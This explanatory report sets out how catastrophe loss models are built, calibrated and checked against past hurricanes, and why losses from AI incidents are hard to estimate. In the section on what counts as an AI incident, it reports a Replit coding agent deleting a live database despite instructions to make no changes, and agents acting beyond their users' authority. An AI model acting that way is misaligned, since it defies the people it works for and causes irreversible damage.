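# Calibrating impact estimates for AI incidents without comparable historical events

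## What does an impact estimate contain, and what would calibrate it?

An impact estimate is a prediction of how much damage an event would do if it happened, given as either a single amount or a probability distribution over amounts. The unit may be money, lives or days of disruption. Insurers use impact estimates to set premiums and decide how much capital to hold, and governments use them to judge whether a flood defence is worth its cost. For hurricanes and earthquakes, the estimates usually come from a catastrophe model, which is software that combines simulated events, the things exposed to them, the damage done and the resulting financial loss. Its builders can check the model, at least in part, by rerunning past storms and comparing the modelled losses with the actual ones. For large incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), there are almost no past events to rerun, so this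 usual check is not available.

Insurers did not always have such models. Until the early 1990s many of them judged hurricane risk from their own past claims. That works for car accidents, which are common enough for last year's claims to be a fair guide to next year's. Severe hurricanes are too rare for it. According to NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide by the association of US state insurance regulators, modellers put the insured loss from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 at up to $13 billion shortly after landfall, and insurers who went by their claims history did not believe it. The final figure was $15.5 billion, and several insurers failed. (The modellers were too low as well, though by much less.)

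### The parts of a catastrophe model

A modeller starts with a catalogue of simulated events. Each simulated hurricane has a track, a strength, a yearly probability and a footprint, meaning the wind speed at every place it crosses. The catalogue holds tens to hundreds of thousands of events, according to Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), a World Bank training note. Most of these storms never happened. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, describes the usual method as varying a few hundred historical records until there are tens of thousands of events. Simulating ten thousand years this way produces more possible storms from the same short record, so it doesn't provide ten thousand years of evidence.

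The next component is the exposure, which is the buildings, people or firms that an event could harm, along with their location, value and anything else that affects how badly they would be harmed, such as the age of a roof. The model fills gaps in an insurer's data with default assumptions, which makes the result less certain.

The damage function then converts the intensity of an event at an asset into the share of the asset's value lost. Modellers derive it from insurance claims after past events or from engineering tests. The same gust can damage neighbouring houses very differently, so *Modelling methodology*, Oasis LMF's documentation of an open-source modelling platform, describes a spread of outcomes around the average share lost at each wind speed. The Financial Protection Forum rates the uncertainty in this part of the model as high, because there are few events to learn from and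 many factors affect how much damage a building suffers.

Last come the financial terms, which settle who bears the loss. Suppose a house worth $400,000 meets a wind at which the damage function gives 50 percent. The damage is $200,000. If the policy has a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $150,000, the insurer pays $150,000 and the owner bears the other $50,000. Before those terms apply, the loss from one event is a plain sum over everything exposed:

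*loss from an event = sum over all assets of (value × share of value lost)*

Running the whole catalogue in this way yields a loss for every simulated year. Dividing the total by the number of years gives the average annual loss. The exceedance curve keeps more detail by giving, for each amount, the probability that losses in a year will exceed it. If 100 of 10,000 simulated years contain an event that costs more than $100 million, the yearly probability of such an event is 1 percent. Insurers call $100 million the 100-year loss, which misleads people because losses that large can occur in consecutive years. A curve may refer to the largest single event in a year or to the total of all the year's events, and anyone comparing two curves has to know which each one uses.

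### Size, frequency and who pays

An insurer that loses $10 million every year and one that loses $1 billion once a century have the same average annual loss. But their exceedance curves differ greatly, and only the second insurer needs to worry about surviving a bad year. The size of a loss and its frequency should therefore be treated separately. An impact estimate describes how bad an event would be if it happened, while an exceedance curve also requires the event's frequency.

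Experts can know much more about how often incidents will happen than about how much damage each will do. Nuclear insurers had very little accident data when they judged that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put the figure at once in 20,000. For a fleet of 400 reactors, that is the difference between one incident a year and one in fifty years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long report whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, cites a retrospective study that found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging evidence for expert judgement about frequency, but a rate per reactor-year doesn't include the dollar loss from each incident.

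Economic loss is the total cost of an event, and insured loss is the part that insurers pay. The gap is wide even for familiar hazards. NAIC puts global economic losses from weather and climate events in 2023 at $380 billion, of which insurance covered 31 percent, or about $118 billion. Trout and colleagues put the insured share of cyber losses across the economy at between 1 and 10 percent. At that share, using insurance claims as the total cost of cyber incidents would understate it by a factor of 10 to 100.

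Estimates of economic loss also differ in which losses they include. NAIC separates direct losses, such as wrecked buildings, from indirect losses, such as business interruption, and from residual effects, such as higher builders' prices after a disaster. Two estimates for the same storm can therefore differ widely even when the estimators agree about what the storm did.

### Calibration, validation and hindcasts

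Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output agrees with evidence. If a damage function gives a 20 percent loss at a wind speed where claims average 30 percent, the modeller raises the curve. Validation means testing whether the model is good enough for a stated use. *Taking catastrophe models out of the black box* (2022), an article from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, gives the example of two mature hurricane models that roughly agree on total losses but differ widely on individual properties. Such a model might be good enough for estimating losses across an insurer's whole portfolio but not for pricing the insurance on one beach house.

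A hindcast runs a model on the conditions of a past event so that modellers can compare the output with what happened. The Financial Protection Forum treats comparison with historical losses as the minimum check, and asks for checks on each component as well as on the whole model. Modellers can use the same past event to calibrate a model or to validate it, but an event they have already used to set the parameters is a weak test of them.

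In forecasting, "calibrated" has another meaning. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things to which she gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. This is a property of a set of forecasts, so checking it takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and rare events provide few. If the true chance of some loss is 1 percent a year, the chance of thirty years without it is about 74 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent a year, that figure is about 55 percent, so thirty years without the loss would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

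Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. Experts with an excellent record of forecasting elections have shown that they know how unsure to be about elections, but their record does not establish what a software failure costs per day. A model whose parameters fit past losses closely can still give poor probabilities for future ones.

### What counts as an AI incident

For the purpose of estimating losses, an AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms someone. In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as a thief who impersonates an executive with synthetic video. In a malfunction, the system gets something wrong. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. A fault can also be in a model that thousands of products share. AI agents, which plan and take actions with little or no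 human oversight, may also act outside the authority their users gave them. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to make no changes.

The categories overlap, and the Replit case is also a malfunction. For a loss estimate, they differ mostly in how far the harm spreads. The chatbot cost one airline one discount. A fault in a shared model could cause losses at many firms on the same day, which insurers call accumulation. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments.

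### Why comparable events are scarce

Large accumulating losses have hardly occurred, so modellers have little data for calibrating estimates of them. Trout and colleagues looked at weaknesses that all current AI models might share, such as malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and found demonstrations by researchers but no major loss.

Smaller losses do happen, but they are poorly recorded. Damage functions are usually built from insurance claims files, and very few of these exist for AI. According to the same group, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies written for other risks, such as cyber or professional liability, with no separate price or record for AI. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and others take years.

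Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that US state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to add such exclusions. Losses that no policy covers seldom produce claims, so the exclusions will probably make future loss records sparser too. The paper also applies a standard nine-part test of whether insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI fails outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, because an insurer cannot see which models a customer runs or how it runs them. Drawing the far end of an exceedance curve requires both maximum loss and loss frequency.

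The pace of change in AI also makes past losses hard to use. Old hurricane losses are already awkward for this reason, though building codes and construction methods shift over decades, while AI systems change within the term of a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year.

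They also built rough indices of AI incidents and AI usage. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents about doubled each year while usage grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80 percent over the period. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. But the worst single losses seem to be growing, from an invented refund to lawsuits over deaths. If both trends are real, anyone who applied 2023 figures to 2025 would have overstated incidents per unit of use about fivefold and understated their severity.

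People also dispute whether a given loss belongs in the record. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool that someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. A fraud with synthetic video might be recorded as crime, as social engineering or as a cyber incident. Some losses are never recorded, because an agent can go on producing plausible but wrong work without a visible breakdown.

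Finally, some harms have no price. A court may put a sum on a death years later, but diffuse harms to society rarely reach a court. A database that counts these harms alongside unpaid invoices therefore contains few monetary amounts that a loss modeller can add up.

### A failed AI service

A small invented example helps to show what such gaps do to an estimate. Suppose many firms run part of their business on one AI service, and the service fails. The simplest estimate of the loss is:

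*loss = firms affected × cost per firm per day × days*

If an outage costs 10,000 firms $50,000 each per day for 2 days, the loss is $1 billion. This calculation is a catastrophe model with only one event in its catalogue. The number of firms is the exposure, the length of the outage is the intensity, and the daily cost per firm is a very crude damage function. The formula doesn't include frequency, so it estimates the size of the loss but can't produce an exceedance curve. It also leaves out financial terms, so the $1 billion is an economic loss. The insured loss might be a small fraction of that, since Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently exclude large outages at model providers and keep policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

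Of the three inputs, the number of affected firms is the closest to being measurable today, because providers know who their customers are. But a provider's customer list would not match the firms affected. Some firms depend on the model through another company's software and may not know it, while some customers would be unaffected because, as Trout and colleagues note, most application developers keep a backup with a second provider. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same providers, cloud hosts and tools. Providers and their larger customers could produce a decent count if they pooled what they know, but until they do, outsiders have to estimate.

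The number of days can be measured for ordinary outages, but the example concerns a failure that routine repair did not fix, so its duration is a guess.

The daily cost is the weakest input. One firm could work out its own figure from its accounts, or by switching the service off for an afternoon, but an average over 10,000 firms in different trades is guesswork at present. A law office that drafts a contract two days late may lose almost nothing, while a retailer whose orders all pass through an agent may lose two days of sales. The cost may also change from day to day, since staff may cope by hand at first and then fall behind as work piles up.

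Errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the loss could be anywhere from $125 million to $8 billion.

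## How are catastrophe models checked against past events?

A hurricane modeller whose estimate ranges from $125 million to $8 billion would try to narrow it by running the model on past storms. This takes a lot of work, because the modeller has to reconstruct both the storm and the town as it was on the day the storm hit.

### Rerunning a storm

The first step is to reconstruct the event. The public record of Atlantic hurricanes gives each storm's position, central pressure and highest wind every six hours. A wind model turns those points into a wind speed for every place the storm crossed, and modellers compare the result with weather station readings where there are any. Older storms have fewer and poorer readings, partly because stations used to fail more often at peak winds, according to Lloyd's' *External catastrophe Model validation* (2012). This is a sample document from the London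 insurance market that shows insurers how to check a model they have bought. (The insurer in it is fictional, and so are its test results.)

The second step is to rebuild the exposure. Verisk, a US modelling firm, recommends using the policies that were in force on the day of the storm. The modelled losses are then in that day's money, so the modeller can compare them directly with the claims. Most insurers instead run their current policies through the model and scale the old claims up to present values, which is quicker.

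That shortcut can give badly wrong results if the insurer's business has changed. In the Lloyd's example, six of the ten clients with the largest losses from Hurricane Rita in 2005 were no longer clients by 2011. The insurer had also shifted its business away from the coast and changed its deductibles. A modelled Rita loss based on the 2011 policies would therefore not be comparable with the insurer's actual loss in 2005.

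Next, the modeller applies the damage function to each building, then the deductible and limit of its policy. Working building by building matters because claims depend on how damage is distributed as well as on its average. Suppose the houses in a street suffer an average of $20,000 of damage and every policy has a $10,000 deductible. If every house suffers exactly $20,000, the insurer pays $10,000 per house. If half the houses suffer $40,000 and the others nothing, the average damage is the same, but the insurer pays $30,000 on each damaged house, or $15,000 per house overall, which is 50 percent more.

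The last step is to compare the modelled loss with the claims, and this requires knowing which claims the storm caused. Verisk tested its flood models on $70 billion of claims from the National Flood Insurance Program, a US federal scheme. For Hurricane Ivan in 2004, it drew a band along the storm's track as wide as the area of tropical-storm-force winds. It counted a claim inside the band if the date of loss fell between two days before landfall and the end of the storm, and the claim opened within a year.

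Verisk then had to separate sea damage from rain damage, since different parts of its models cover them. It counted a claim as sea damage if the property lay inside the area that its own reconstruction showed the sea had flooded. Where it knew only a claim's ZIP code, it counted the claim as sea damage if the sea had reached any part of that ZIP code. So the "actual" loss in this comparison depends partly on Verisk's own judgement.

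Loss totals for the whole insurance industry are estimates too. The US service PCS produces them by surveying insurers, adjusters and officials after a catastrophe and combining the answers with a database of buildings. Its totals leave out damage from storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Lloyd's points out that people claim for a lot of surge damage under their wind policies, so it is unclear whether a modeller should include surge when comparing a model with a PCS total.

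### Components, single storms and the whole curve

A hindcast of one storm tests the wind model, exposure data, damage functions and policy terms together. A wrong total doesn't show which component caused the error, so modellers also test the components separately.

Hurricane frequency is a good example because the data are simple. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a state panel that reviews hurricane models, includes a 125-year record of Florida landfalls in its rulebook, the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). The record has 74 years with no hurricane, 31 with one, 16 with two and 4 with three. If a modeller assumes that hurricanes arrive independently at the record's average rate of 0.6 a year, the expected counts are about 69 years with none, 41 with one, 12 with two and 3 with three or more. The record has more years with no hurricane, and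 more with two or more, than this assumption predicts. Part of the mismatch may be chance, but the commission would expect the modeller to justify it.

The rate of the most destructive storms is much harder to check. Only 3 of the 75 landfalls on record were category 5, the strongest class of hurricane, so one more or one fewer would have changed the estimated rate by a third.

Modellers check some components partly against other models because they have so little data. For example, few storms have reliable readings of how quickly a hurricane weakens over land. According to Lloyd's, the modelling firm RMS therefore simulated more than 1,000 years of landfalls with a numerical weather model, compared them with the historical record and added them to the observations. For damage functions, RMS relies on claims where it has plenty, as for single-family houses, and on engineering judgement for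 many commercial buildings. It then compares the whole set with actual losses from several storms and insurers and revises the functions if necessary, so this step is used for calibration as well as testing.

Comparing modelled and actual losses for a single storm is a stricter test when the losses are broken down by area, because an overestimate in one county can cancel an underestimate in another in the total. Verisk compared modelled and actual flood losses county by county for the Louisiana floods of 2016 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017. It describes the agreement as robust for both but doesn't state the size of the error.

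Finally, modellers can check the whole loss distribution by comparing the model's average annual loss or exceedance curve with losses over many past years. Verisk did this with 40 years of flood claims and reports good agreement. It says the modelled average should be somewhat higher than the observed one, because 40 years may not include disasters as rare as a major levee failure. Any comparison over several decades requires normalisation, which restates old losses in present-day terms.

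### Normalising old losses

A hurricane that hit a stretch of empty coast in 1926 might hit a city today. Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (1999), gave a simple formula for adjusting past losses:

*normalised loss = original loss × inflation factor × wealth factor × population factor*

Each factor is a quantity's current value divided by its value in the year of the storm. The inflation factor uses a general price index. The wealth factor uses the national value of buildings, equipment and durable goods per person, adjusted for inflation. The population factor covers only the coastal counties the storm hit hardest.

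Their worked example is the New England hurricane of 1938, which caused an estimated $306 million of damage. Between 1938 and 1995, prices rose by a factor of 11.75 and wealth per person by a factor of 2.224. The population of the 11 affected coastal counties grew from 2.336 million to 4.860 million, a factor of 2.080. So the same storm in 1995 would have cost:

*$306 million × 11.75 × 2.224 × 2.080 = about $16.6 billion*

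Adjusting for inflation alone would have given only $3.6 billion. The three factors together multiply the loss by about 54 over 57 years, or a doubling roughly every ten years. Lloyd's cites the same rule of thumb from later studies, but warns that this rate was too high for the decade before 2012, when building in the exposed parts of the United States had stopped for a long period.

Raw hurricane losses rise steeply over the twentieth century, but after normalisation, losses were higher in the decade from 1926 to 1935 than in the decade from 1986 to 1995. The costliest storm after normalisation is the Miami hurricane of 1926, at more than $80 billion in 1998 values, almost three times the normalised loss from Hurricane Andrew.

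The formula does not account for changes in how well buildings withstand wind. It counts people rather than the buildings that storms damage, and the number of homes has grown faster than the population. It also misses second homes, which are probably more common on the coast. Pielke and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems and suggest using census data to correct for them.

Modellers can check a normalised loss only indirectly, because the same storm doesn't strike the same place twice. Storms of similar strength should cause similar losses once the modeller has adjusted for growth. Normalised losses should also follow known changes in the climate, and Landsea and Pielke found that theirs reflected the El Niño cycle, which affects how many hurricanes form in the Atlantic.

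Verisk's flood data show how the choice of growth measure can distort the result. The firm first scaled old losses by the growth in the total amount insured in each ZIP code. But the flood programme had changed its coverage, which produced implausibly large factors in some places. Verisk instead used the number of insured properties, inflation and home values. On that basis, the inland floods of 1979 would have cost the programme about $5.1 billion in 2019. Even then, the scaled-up loss in a few ZIP codes exceeded the total amount insured there, and the firm had to reduce the factors by hand.

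### Skill against a baseline

A model's estimates can come close to actual losses and still be no better than a crude guess. Pielke and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster of the 1880s who predicted each day whether there would be a tornado. He was right 96.6 percent of the time, but predicting "no tornado" every day would have been right 98.2 percent.

Forecasters therefore measure skill, meaning a forecast's improvement over a simple baseline. For the weather, the baseline is the long-run average for the place and date. For catastrophe losses, Pielke and colleagues propose the normalised losses of similar past storms. In their example, an insurer's past losses suggest that a storm will cost it $100 million. Three models predict $200 million, $175 million and $50 million, and the actual loss is $150 million.

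The baseline was wrong by $50 million. The $175 million model was wrong by only $25 million, so it showed skill. The $200 million model was wrong by $50 million and added nothing to the baseline. The $50 million model was wrong by $100 million, and the insurer would have done better without it. A common way to score this is:

*skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error)*

The three models score 0.5, 0 and −1. One storm is far too little evidence to rank them, and a proper test would compare whole probability distributions. Pielke and colleagues suggest that insurers pool their records, since every storm affects many portfolios, providing many comparisons. Pooling would help a lot with testing damage functions but less with testing frequency estimates, because it doesn't increase the number of storms observed.

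Pielke and colleagues also compared their normalised record with a leading commercial model. Applied Insurance Research (AIR) gave them its estimates of what past hurricanes would have cost insurers if they had struck in 1998. They normalised the total losses from the same storms, adding a factor for growth in homes relative to population. For 1952 to 1995, AIR's insured losses came to 56 percent of the normalised total. In recent storms, insurers had actually paid about 50 percent of total losses. On these figures, AIR's estimates were about 12 percent higher than the record implied, and the ratio was roughly stable over several decades.

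They concluded that the model seemed reasonable in the aggregate. That is fair, but the test is mild, because a sum over four decades can hide large errors for individual storms and the 50 percent figure is rough. The test also doesn't measure skill, since it used the normalised losses as the standard of accuracy rather than as a rival forecast.

### An open calibration and its errors

Commercial modellers seldom publish enough for outsiders to repeat their work. In *Regional tropical cyclone impact functions for globally consistent risk assessments*, Eberenz, Lüthi and Bresch (2021) calibrated damage functions for nine regions of the world with open-source software and published their data and code.

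They reconstructed winds from storm tracks between 1980 and 2017 on a grid of 10 km squares. They estimated exposure by spreading each country's total assets across the grid according to population and night-time brightness. They took reported losses from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and normalised them by multiplying each by the growth in the country's GDP up to 2014. This method is cruder than the three-factor formula but possible for every country.

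Their damage function gives no damage below a wind speed of 25.7 metres per second. Above that, the share of value lost is:

*share lost = v³ ÷ (1 + v³), where v = (wind speed − 25.7) ÷ (V_half − 25.7)*

The calibration fitted only V_half, the wind speed at which assets lose half their value. Earlier work had shown that also fitting the threshold of 25.7 metres per second gave physically implausible values in some regions. The starting point was a US V_half of 74.7 metres per second. With that value, a wind of 50 metres per second destroys about 11 percent of an asset's value. The fitted values ranged from 46.8 metres per second, with which the same wind would destroy about 60 percent, to 190.5, with which it would destroy about 0.3 percent.

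There are two sensible ways to choose V_half, and they can give very different values. One makes the total modelled loss in a region equal the total reported loss. The other minimises the typical error for a single storm, treating an estimate ten times too high as equal in error to one ten times too low. Suppose two storms each cost $100 million, and the model estimates $190 million for one and $10 million for the other. The totals match, but the typical error, on the measure Eberenz and colleagues use, is a factor of about 5.4.

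With the US damage function, the model overstated total losses by a factor of about 36 in a region comprising Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and understated them by a factor of 5 in Madagascar and Mozambique. Regional calibration removed these biases because it fitted the model to the total losses. Estimates for individual storms remained far off after calibration, with a little over half of the storms worldwide coming within a factor of ten of the reported loss and some wrong by several orders of magnitude.

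For the United States and Canada, the two fitting methods gave similar average annual losses of $19 billion and $22 billion, against about $20 billion reported. For the Philippines, they gave $0.8 billion and $14 billion, against $1.1 billion reported. The model overstated the loss more than tenfold for 16 of the 19 storms that hit Manila directly. But for Tropical Storm Ketsana in 2009, it gave only 0.2 percent of the reported loss, because floods and landslides caused the damage and the model includes only wind. For Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, it gave about a sixth of the reported loss. Eberenz and colleagues attribute this relatively close result to luck, because the model overstated wind damage in the cities, which partly made up for leaving out storm surge.

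The selection of storms probably makes the fit look better than it is. The researchers matched 848 reported losses to storm tracks, but dropped 314 of them because the model gave no damage. They removed another 61 because the modelled and reported losses differed by more than a factor of 1,000, which they thought probably meant a wrong match or a faulty report. This left 473. They judged the reliability of the fit by how far the two methods disagreed and how much the best V_half varied from storm to storm, but did not test it on storms held out from the calibration. They advise using the functions for regional totals and not for single storms.

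### What Florida requires of modellers

When Pielke and colleagues wrote in 1999, reviewers mostly examined a model's input data, its sensitivity to changes in parameters, its agreement with other models and the modellers' résumés. They also tested individual components, but nobody had systematically compared modelled losses with the long-term record. The insurance commissioners of Texas and Florida had both recommended that models play no formal role in setting rates.

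Florida has detailed rules for comparing hurricane models with past losses. Its legislature set up a commission in 1995, and insurers that file for a hurricane rate must use methods or models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. Under the 2025 standards, a model must estimate past losses without bias. The comparisons must use claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, which the state created. They must cover Hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), as well as Helene and Milton (both 2024) as far as data exist.

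A modeller must submit four comparisons of modelled and actual losses for personal residential policies and one for commercial residential policies, broken down by categories such as construction type, type of cover or county. The modeller must use winds from the model under review rather than a published wind map of the storm, so errors in the reconstruction show up in the losses. The modeller must also list which years of data were used to fit each storm parameter and which were used to validate it, so a reviewer can see whether they overlap. A separate comparison with Citizens' claims may remain a trade secret.

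The commission doesn't set a numerical pass mark for these loss comparisons. The model should "reasonably reproduce" known losses, and the difference between its average annual loss and the historical one should be statistically reasonable. The commission does set a limit for simulation noise, which must stay below 2.5 percent of the estimated loss in each county. This is much easier to meet, because a modeller can reduce the noise by running more simulations.

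Lloyd's reproduces the averages that modellers submitted under Florida's 2009 standards, for residential property:

| Model | Simulated storms: average annual loss ($ billion) | Historical storms: average annual loss ($ billion) | Simulated above historical |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS v11 | 3.47 | 2.67 | 30% |
| ARA | 5.28 | 4.13 | 28% |
| AIR | 3.62 | 2.84 | 27% |
| EQE | 3.99 | 3.26 | 22% |
| RMS v10 | 3.26 | 2.80 | 16% |

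For RMS v11, whose basic wind model the commission accepted, average annual losses were 30 percent higher from the simulated storms than from the historical ones. Each firm calculated the historical losses by running past storms through its own model, not from insurance claims, so the comparison mainly tests whether the simulated storms resemble the historical ones. The damage functions affect both figures, so an error in them could largely cancel out. The historical averages differ by as much as 55 percent between models, presumably because the firms disagree about winds and damage.

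RMS says the simulated losses are higher because 110 years is too short to include every kind of extreme storm. A short record can understate average losses. Suppose a $40 billion storm occurs once in 200 years on average, which adds $0.2 billion a year to the true average loss. A 110-year record has about a 58 percent chance of containing no such storm, so most records of that length would understate the average. But a modeller could give the same explanation for a catalogue whose storms were too strong or too frequent. In the Lloyd's example, the historical average is 73 percent of the modelled one, and 83 percent after leaving out simulated events too rare to expect in the record. If those illustrative figures are realistic, missing extremes explain only part of the difference.

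### What Lloyd's asks of users

Florida examines the model itself, while Lloyd's focuses on whether a model suits the insurer using it. Its 2012 document, written for Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital, suggests that an insurer first understand the model, keeping the seller's claims separate from its own opinions and doing some independent checks. The insurer then compares the model with its own portfolio, and finally makes a formal recommendation on whether to use it and with what adjustments. The amount of work should depend on how much of the insurer's total risk comes from the hazard, and no single check is compulsory.

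The fictional insurer covers many schools, and a new version of the model rated schools as much more vulnerable to wind. Their share of the insurer's 200-year loss rose from 18 to 23 percent. When the insurer entered the buildings separately by type, such as sports hall or office, the share fell to 19 percent, which was closer to its past claims. This may well describe the schools better, but it also brings the model nearer to a short claims history that a few lucky years could have produced.

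The insurer's comparison with its own hurricane losses was inconclusive because its business had changed too much since 2005 and recent storms had been too small to test the part of the exceedance curve that mattered most. The document also lists typical gaps in such models. They may leave out losses that a firm suffers because its supplier has stopped working, and losses from business interruption without physical damage. The losses from the failed AI service in the earlier example would all be of these two kinds.

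### Estimates made during the storm

In a hindcast, the modeller already has the storm's full track and usually knows what it cost. An estimate issued as a storm comes ashore is a harder test, because the modeller can't adjust the model to fit a loss that hasn't been counted. The early estimates for Hurricane Andrew did fairly well, since the highest was about 16 percent too low.

Later results were less impressive. The reinsurance broker JLT Re studied the estimates that modelling firms issued for major Atlantic hurricanes from 2004 onwards, as summarised in Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope*. It found that the firms tended to underestimate losses significantly, except for the 2017 storms. As a storm went on, the range of estimates didn't always narrow, and their accuracy didn't always improve.

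The models did relatively well on storms that caused moderate losses, mainly through wind, but badly on Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where a significant share of the cost, possibly most, came from things they didn't include. The modelling firms have since added many of these. JLT Re says accuracy has improved over time, but it calls the results for Harvey, Irma and Maria in 2017 mixed and advises insurers to challenge the more extreme estimates.

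These results are less favourable than the modellers' own hindcasts, although both include Harvey. They differ partly because they measured different things. JLT Re looked at several firms' estimates of the whole industry's loss, made before the claims were known. Verisk's close match for Harvey covers only claims on the federal flood programme and comes from models the firm updated in 2020, when it already had those claims.

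## What does a close fit to past events show?

The match between Verisk's modelled losses and the actual losses from Hurricane Harvey is evidence for its flood models, even though the firm already had the claims when it updated them. How strong that evidence is depends on what else could have produced the match. The losses may agree because the model describes storms and buildings well, because two errors in it cancel, or because the modeller kept adjusting it until they agreed.

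### What a fit supports

A model that closely fits many past events is unlikely to have a large bias for events of the same kind. Eberenz and colleagues found a 36-fold error when they applied a US damage function around Japan. Anyone who compared a model with decades of regional losses would notice an error that large.

A close fit is also evidence that the software works. In the US damage function, damage begins at a wind speed of 25.7 metres per second. A program that treated 50 metres per second as 50 miles per hour would convert it to about 22 metres per second and report no damage. A modeller would notice the error after rerunning even one severe storm.

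A fit can also show that one model is better than another. Suppose the recorded losses had a probability of 20 percent under model A and 5 percent under model B. The losses then support A over B by a factor of four, called the likelihood ratio, whatever anyone thought of the two models beforehand. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013) uses this ratio to measure how strongly evidence supports one model over a rival. The ratio only compares models that someone has proposed, so A could fit much better than B and still be poor.

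A modeller can learn more from a clear miss than from a match. The hydrologists Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that evidence can disprove a theory but never prove it. But a miss can be hard to interpret, because the comparison also depends on the loss data and the reconstructed storm. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, point out that a failed comparison shows that something is wrong but often doesn't show what.

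Hurricane Michael, for example, hit Florida in October 2018 with winds that the National Hurricane Center put at 155 miles per hour. Six months later the center raised the figure to 160, according to *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?*, an article by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. With the US damage function, that correction raises the share of value lost where the wind was strongest from about 41 to 45 percent. Even a perfect model run on the original wind speed would therefore have underestimated losses there by about 8 percent. Guy Carpenter adds that a model's estimate may also be off because the insurer's buildings are weaker or stronger than the typical ones in the model.

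Once a modeller has excluded these explanations, a large miss can show what the model lacks. The wind-only model left out the floods from Tropical Storm Ketsana, and no plausible correction to the wind speed would have made up for that omission.

### Errors that cancel

In the example of the failed AI service, a two-day outage cost $1 billion. Suppose one modeller assumes that it hit 10,000 firms and cost each one $50,000 a day, while another assumes that it hit 40,000 firms and cost each one $12,500 a day. Both models reproduce the loss exactly. But for a two-day outage that hits 100,000 firms, the first model predicts a loss of $10 billion and the second predicts $2.5 billion. The match with the past outage gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

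More outages of the same service might not help distinguish the two models. If the next one hits half as many firms for four days, both models give $1 billion again. Their estimates will keep matching as long as people record only the total loss and the duration.

Counting the firms affected in the original outage would distinguish between the models. The provider could start from its own records of which accounts went down and ask the software companies among its customers how many of their clients lost service. Surveying a random sample of affected firms about their daily costs would also work, since the models differ fourfold on that figure. The survey is less reliable because a few firms with enormous losses could dominate the average, and a small sample might miss them.

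Oreskes and colleagues call this problem non-uniqueness, meaning that more than one model can produce the same output. They note that in one special case, where a model's errors cancel out, the modeller often can't tell that this has happened.

Hurricane models that fit past losses well can also disagree widely about average annual losses. *Hurricane loss estimation models* (Watson and Johnson, 2004) reports a study for the state of North Carolina that combined nine wind models, four models of how the ground slows the wind, and nine damage models from the published literature in every possible way, giving 324 complete loss models. The study tested these against a major insurer's losses from Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew and against the total losses from other storms, then calculated average annual losses for North Carolina and Florida. Among scientifically defensible combinations that did well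 against the observed losses, the annual losses varied about as much as they do among commercial models, which often differ by a factor of three or more.

Johnson later extended the exercise to 972 models by adding three ways of estimating how often storms occur. *Hurricane Modeling, Tracking and Damage Prediction* (Johnson, 2009), a set of conference slides, plots the lowest, median and highest result for each county in Florida. Johnson attributes the disagreement mainly to the choice of components, especially the wind model, and says that differences in some weather inputs can change the results even when they are too small to measure. He suggests that Florida's commission use the spread as a baseline for judging the models it receives. That seems useful, though the spread is only a lower limit on the uncertainty, because all 972 models could share a mistake.

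Calibration can hide errors of this kind. In one region, Eberenz and colleagues fitted a damage function in which assets lost half their value only at a wind speed of 190.5 metres per second, far above any that a weather station has recorded in a tropical cyclone. Most likely, the winds, the asset values or the reported losses were wrong, and calibration adjusted the damage function to compensate. The modelled total then matched the reported one, but correcting the asset values later would have made the match worse.

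### Reconstructed and simulated storms

A hindcast uses reconstructed storms, while an exceedance curve comes from simulated ones. Guy Carpenter explains that modellers customise each reconstruction of a past storm. They start with wind measurements, fill the gaps by inferring the wind from observed damage, and also draw on insurers' claims. Simulated storms have no damage to observe, so modellers use a general procedure to generate all their footprints.

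A fault in the reconstructions may therefore be absent from the simulated storms. Guy Carpenter gives the example of past storms whose modelled winds are too strong on one side of the track. A good fit may not carry over to the simulated storms either. A good reconstruction of Hurricane Andrew shows that a modeller can describe that storm when given plenty of data about it, but the 200-year loss depends on thousands of storms for which nobody has any data.

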